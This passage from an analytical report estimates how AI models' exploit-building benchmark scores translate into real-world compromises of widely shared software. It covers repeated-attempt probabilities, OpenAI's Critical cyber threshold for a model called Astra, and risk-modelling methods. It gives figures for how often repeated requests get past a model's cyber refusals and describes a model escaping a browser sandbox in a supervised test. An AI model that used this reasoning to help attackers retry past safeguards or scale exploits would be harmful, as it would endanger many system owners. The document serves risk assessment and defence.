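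If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of producing an exploit, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98 per cent. A 2 per cent chance is realistic for a difficult target. Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests with standard defences such as address randomisation switched off, then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on. GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120 tasks again, or 2.3 per cent of the full set, and Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157, or 5 per cent. Both percentages are minimums, because the researchers did not repeat the tasks that the models had failed.

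An attacker could afford to try 200 times, since GPT-5.5's runs in the main test cost an estimated $35 each on average, or about $7,000 for 200. The attempts need not alert anyone, because the attacker can test the exploit on a private copy of the product and approach the real targets only when it works.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers can tolerate frequent failures because each attempt costs so little. They are describing criminals who attack many different systems, but the argument is stronger for shared software, because each success against a popular product can produce many victims.

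The official score can also understate what an attacker could achieve, because only break-ins through the intended flaw count, while an attacker could use any flaw that works. Mythos Preview broke into the target in 226 ExploitGym tasks but received credit for only 157, because it used a different flaw in the other 69. GPT-5.5 broke in 210 times and received credit for 120. However, some of the unintended flaws may have been known weaknesses in old software that an up-to-date product would no longer have.

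### Whether repeated attempts are independent

The 98 per cent figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. That is unlikely when all 200 target one flaw. If the flaw is impossible to exploit, or the model lacks an idea it needs, all the attempts would fail for the same reason.

In the beta-binomial model, which analysts also use for joint losses, each flaw has its own success rate. The average across all flaws here is 2 per cent.

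| Correlation between attempts on the same flaw | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 8% |

ExploitGym suggests that the correlation between models' successes is high. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks, but would have shared only about 21 if their successes were independent. GPT-5.5 solved 58 per cent of the tasks that Mythos Preview solved and only 4 per cent of the rest, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6.

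That figure compares single attempts by two models, so it is only a rough guide to repeated attempts by one model. Those attempts may be even more alike, because the model has the same knowledge every time. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests longer attacks, also shows that some tasks are much harder than others for a given model. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved four of the ten scenarios. Its average success rate across all ten was 27 per cent, which implies 45 per cent on the other six if Irregular ran each scenario equally often. Astra solved nine of the ten, including at least three that Sol never solved, so a better model can succeed where many more attempts with an older one did not.

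Attackers can also vary their attempts by using several models or by switching to another flaw in the same product. On its own, Mythos Preview solved 157 ExploitGym tasks, while the seven models in the main test together solved 190. If a product had 20 flaws, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of yielding an exploit, one attempt at each would give a 33 per cent chance of at least one success.

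AI agents sometimes achieve more if they are told to continue after giving up. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested this with ExploitBench. On 21 of the easier tasks, the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro achieved 32.4 per cent of the possible capabilities when it could decide when to stop. It reached 53.3 per cent when the researchers told it to continue, and 67.0 per cent when they also improved how its earlier work was summarised. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 per cent on the same tasks, but with a much shorter limit.

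The benefit of letting the agents continue fell quickly. Another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained an average of 1.57 capabilities per run between its 101st and 200th responses, but only 0.04 between its 501st and 600th. The agents sometimes recorded that a step was impossible and relied on that conclusion for the rest of the run. In the cases that Kang and colleagues compared, DeepSeek later achieved 10.6 per cent of the capabilities it had recorded as impossible, so some failures resulted from a wrong conclusion rather than a limit on the model's ability.

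For shared software, the most informative score would be the percentage of flaws that a model exploits at least once, reported for 1, 10, 100 and more attempts. OpenAI's best-of-five scoring for ExploitBench partly does this, but a determined attacker could make far more than five attempts.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such commitments remain voluntary.

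OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached it, making Astra the first model the company has placed there.

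OpenAI's conclusion rests partly on two laboratory tests in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. In one, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser and run commands outside its sandbox. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to that release. In the other test, Astra found new flaws in a hardened operating system and within 12 hours had an exploit that gave a local user full control.

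Irregular's results were less dramatic. Astra did not break into any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest class. In the other classes, its success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones. The assessments may differ because OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 helper agents and many hours, or because "hardened" means something different in each. Outsiders cannot yet determine the reason because OpenAI is withholding the product names and technical details.

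The definition of Critical requires that a model be able to attack many systems, but not that any of them be widely used. A model that could attack 50 specialised industrial products might qualify more easily than one that could attack a single product installed on millions of machines.

The first route to Critical also covers only zero-days. A model that could exploit every published flaw within an hour but never find a new one would not qualify by that route. Such a model could still endanger more systems than one that found a few new flaws in well-protected products, because many owners take weeks to install a fix. The requirement that targets be hardened also draws attention away from neglected systems, which are easier to attack and may be more numerous.

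In the system card, one of the three catastrophic scenarios that OpenAI uses to design its safeguards is a worm-capable exploit against a widely deployed system. The others are disruption of critical infrastructure and a break-in at international financial systems with losses of several billion dollars. For each, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the time, cost or expertise that an attacker needs. The risk of mass compromise can therefore affect which protections OpenAI chooses, though it does not determine when a model crosses the threshold.

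At release, OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to get round its restrictions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. If refusals were independent, someone who made ten such requests to Astra would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Other safeguards, such as monitoring and account bans, make repeated attempts harder than this calculation implies.

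These restrictions also apply only to OpenAI's own models. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of restricted models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, models that anyone can download might match Astra in the first half of 2027.

### Turning scores into estimates of risk

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes a way to connect AI test scores to real attacks. The method starts with a varied set of attack chains, the sequences of stages that attackers go through, from finding a target to stealing data or causing damage. The researchers use attack data and expert interviews to identify the stages that hold attackers back most, then assess whether the abilities shown in AI tests would make those stages easier. Defenders can then concentrate on the stages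 where AI would help attackers most.

This method explains why a model can score high yet give attackers little help. In the PHP attacks, finding vulnerable servers was easy but adapting the exploit to each one was hard, so a model that scanned faster would have helped attackers very little. A model that made the exploit much easier to adapt could have helped them a great deal. If analysts choose chains that each end with one victim, the method won't fully capture the danger of shared software, and they will still have to estimate separately how many other systems the attacker could reach by repeating the chain.

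*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), led by the research organisation SaferAI, develops nine models intended to estimate different cyber risks numerically. Each uses an AI system's benchmark scores to estimate how much the system helps attackers. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method. SaferAI and its partners want policymakers to use such risk models to set thresholds, and developers to use them when deciding whether to release an AI system. They compare the approach with the nuclear industry's gradual shift to numerical risk assessment.

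An explicit risk model lets critics challenge each assumption separately, but it is hard to link evaluation scores to real attacks. If an AI model's score rises by ten points, someone has to estimate how many more attacks will succeed, and real incidents provide little data for that estimate.

Weaknesses in the benchmark also carry over into the estimate. Astra scored 100 per cent on the original ExploitBench but 39 per cent on the newer flaws, so its estimated risk could differ greatly depending on which score analysts used. With the original benchmark, they could not measure how much better the next model was, because it could not score above 100 per cent.

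A single score is also unlikely to capture both quantities that matter most for joint losses, which are how often exploited flaws arrive and what share of users each exploit hits. In the common-shock model, exploit-building tests give some information about how often the flaws arrive. The share of users hit has a larger effect on the worst years, and it depends on how well the exploit transfers between systems.

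### From one test result to systems compromised

A rough calculation shows the gap between a test score and an estimate of the number of victims. Suppose a serious flaw becomes public in a product that runs on a million internet-facing servers. Attackers have a model as capable as Astra but without its safeguards, and they begin their campaign two weeks after the fix is released.

| Input | Value | Basis |
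|---|---|---|
| Servers running the product | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
| Share in an affected version and configuration | 50% | Assumed |
| Share still unpatched after two weeks | 51% | Measured for PHP sites, as an upper limit |
| Chance that the model produces an exploit | 39% | Measured for 20 flaws in V8 |
| Share of vulnerable servers that the exploit fits | 20% | Assumed |
| Share of these that attackers try | 25% | Assumed |
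| Share of attempts that succeed | 10% | Measured in the Palo Alto campaign (24 of 240) |

Half of the million servers have an affected version, and 255,000 of them are still unpatched. If the exploit exists, it works on 51,000 of these, attackers try it on 12,750, and 1,275 are compromised. There is a 39 per cent chance that the exploit exists, so the expected number of compromised servers is about 500. Because every compromise depends on the same exploit, the actual number in this simple model is either about 1,275 or zero.

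Even the measured inputs come from different settings. Owners of PHP servers may patch faster or slower than users of another product, and a flaw in V8 may be easier or harder to exploit than one in server software. The 10 per cent success rate comes from attackers who had already adapted their exploit to their targets, so applying it only to servers that the exploit fits avoids counting the difficulty of adaptation twice.

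The weakest inputs are the share of servers the exploit works on and the share attackers try to attack. The next table varies both and shows how many servers would be compromised, assuming the exploit exists.

| Share that the exploit fits | Attackers try 1% | Attackers try 25% | Attackers try all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 128 | 510 |
| 20% | 51 | 1,275 | 5,100 |
| 100% | 255 | 6,375 | 25,500 |

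The results range from five to 25,500 servers. The lowest attack rate is close to that of the Palo Alto campaign, which targeted 240 of about 19,000 exposed firewalls, or 1.3 per cent. An extortion gang might try to reach every exposed system. By comparison, raising the chance of an exploit from 39 to 100 per cent would multiply the expected number of victims by only 2.6. A better score on the usual exploit-building tests would therefore narrow the estimate much less than better information about transfer and attackers' behaviour would.

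There is some evidence on whether an attack on one target will work on others, but it is mixed. Irregular reproduced one of Astra's new database flaws in several release lines, including the latest, so the flaw itself was widely shared. However, Wang and colleagues note that a change in the version or settings of the Linux kernel can require a different way of exploiting a flaw. Astra adapted its browser exploit to a new target in 12 hours, which shows that a model can do this work, but this was only one change of target.

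A dedicated test could directly measure how well exploits transfer between installations. Researchers would give a model one working exploit and isolated copies of the software, with versions and settings sampled in proportion to how common they are among real owners. They would report how many copies the original exploit compromises, and how many more the model can compromise with each additional hour or $100 of adaptation. Hacktron's trial with the PHP exploit was a small version of this test, with one target per model. A larger test would also show whether adaptation is difficult for only a few unusual setups or for almost every new machine.

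Tests of AI models cannot show how many systems attackers will choose to attack. Decoy servers spread across many networks could show what share of addresses attackers try in the days after a flaw becomes public. Analysts would have to separate working exploits from the broken ones that made up much of the PHP traffic. Cyber ranges could help estimate attackers' capacity. A range with hundreds of defended machines could measure how many systems a group of agents compromises before someone detects them. A range with 20 undefended machines cannot measure this.

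Defenders can use the same model, so the estimate should include what they gain from it. In OpenAI's laboratory tests, Astra also wrote patches for the flaws it had found. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find, reproduce and repair 920 real flaws in 139 open-source projects. Building an exploit can also help defenders see which flaws most urgently need a patch.

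Finding flaws before attackers do only partly reduces the damage. Under the assumptions above, an attack would compromise 2,500 servers before any fix exists and 1,275 two weeks after a fix. If defenders find half of the flaws first and attackers still exploit all of them, the average attack would compromise about 1,890 servers, a quarter fewer than if attackers always came first.

Installing patches faster would help more. If every owner patched as quickly as the managed hosting companies in IPinfo's data, only 3.6 per cent of affected servers would still be unpatched after two weeks, and the number compromised would fall from 1,275 to 90. AI could help by testing and installing updates, but a high score for writing patches is not evidence that owners will let it do so.
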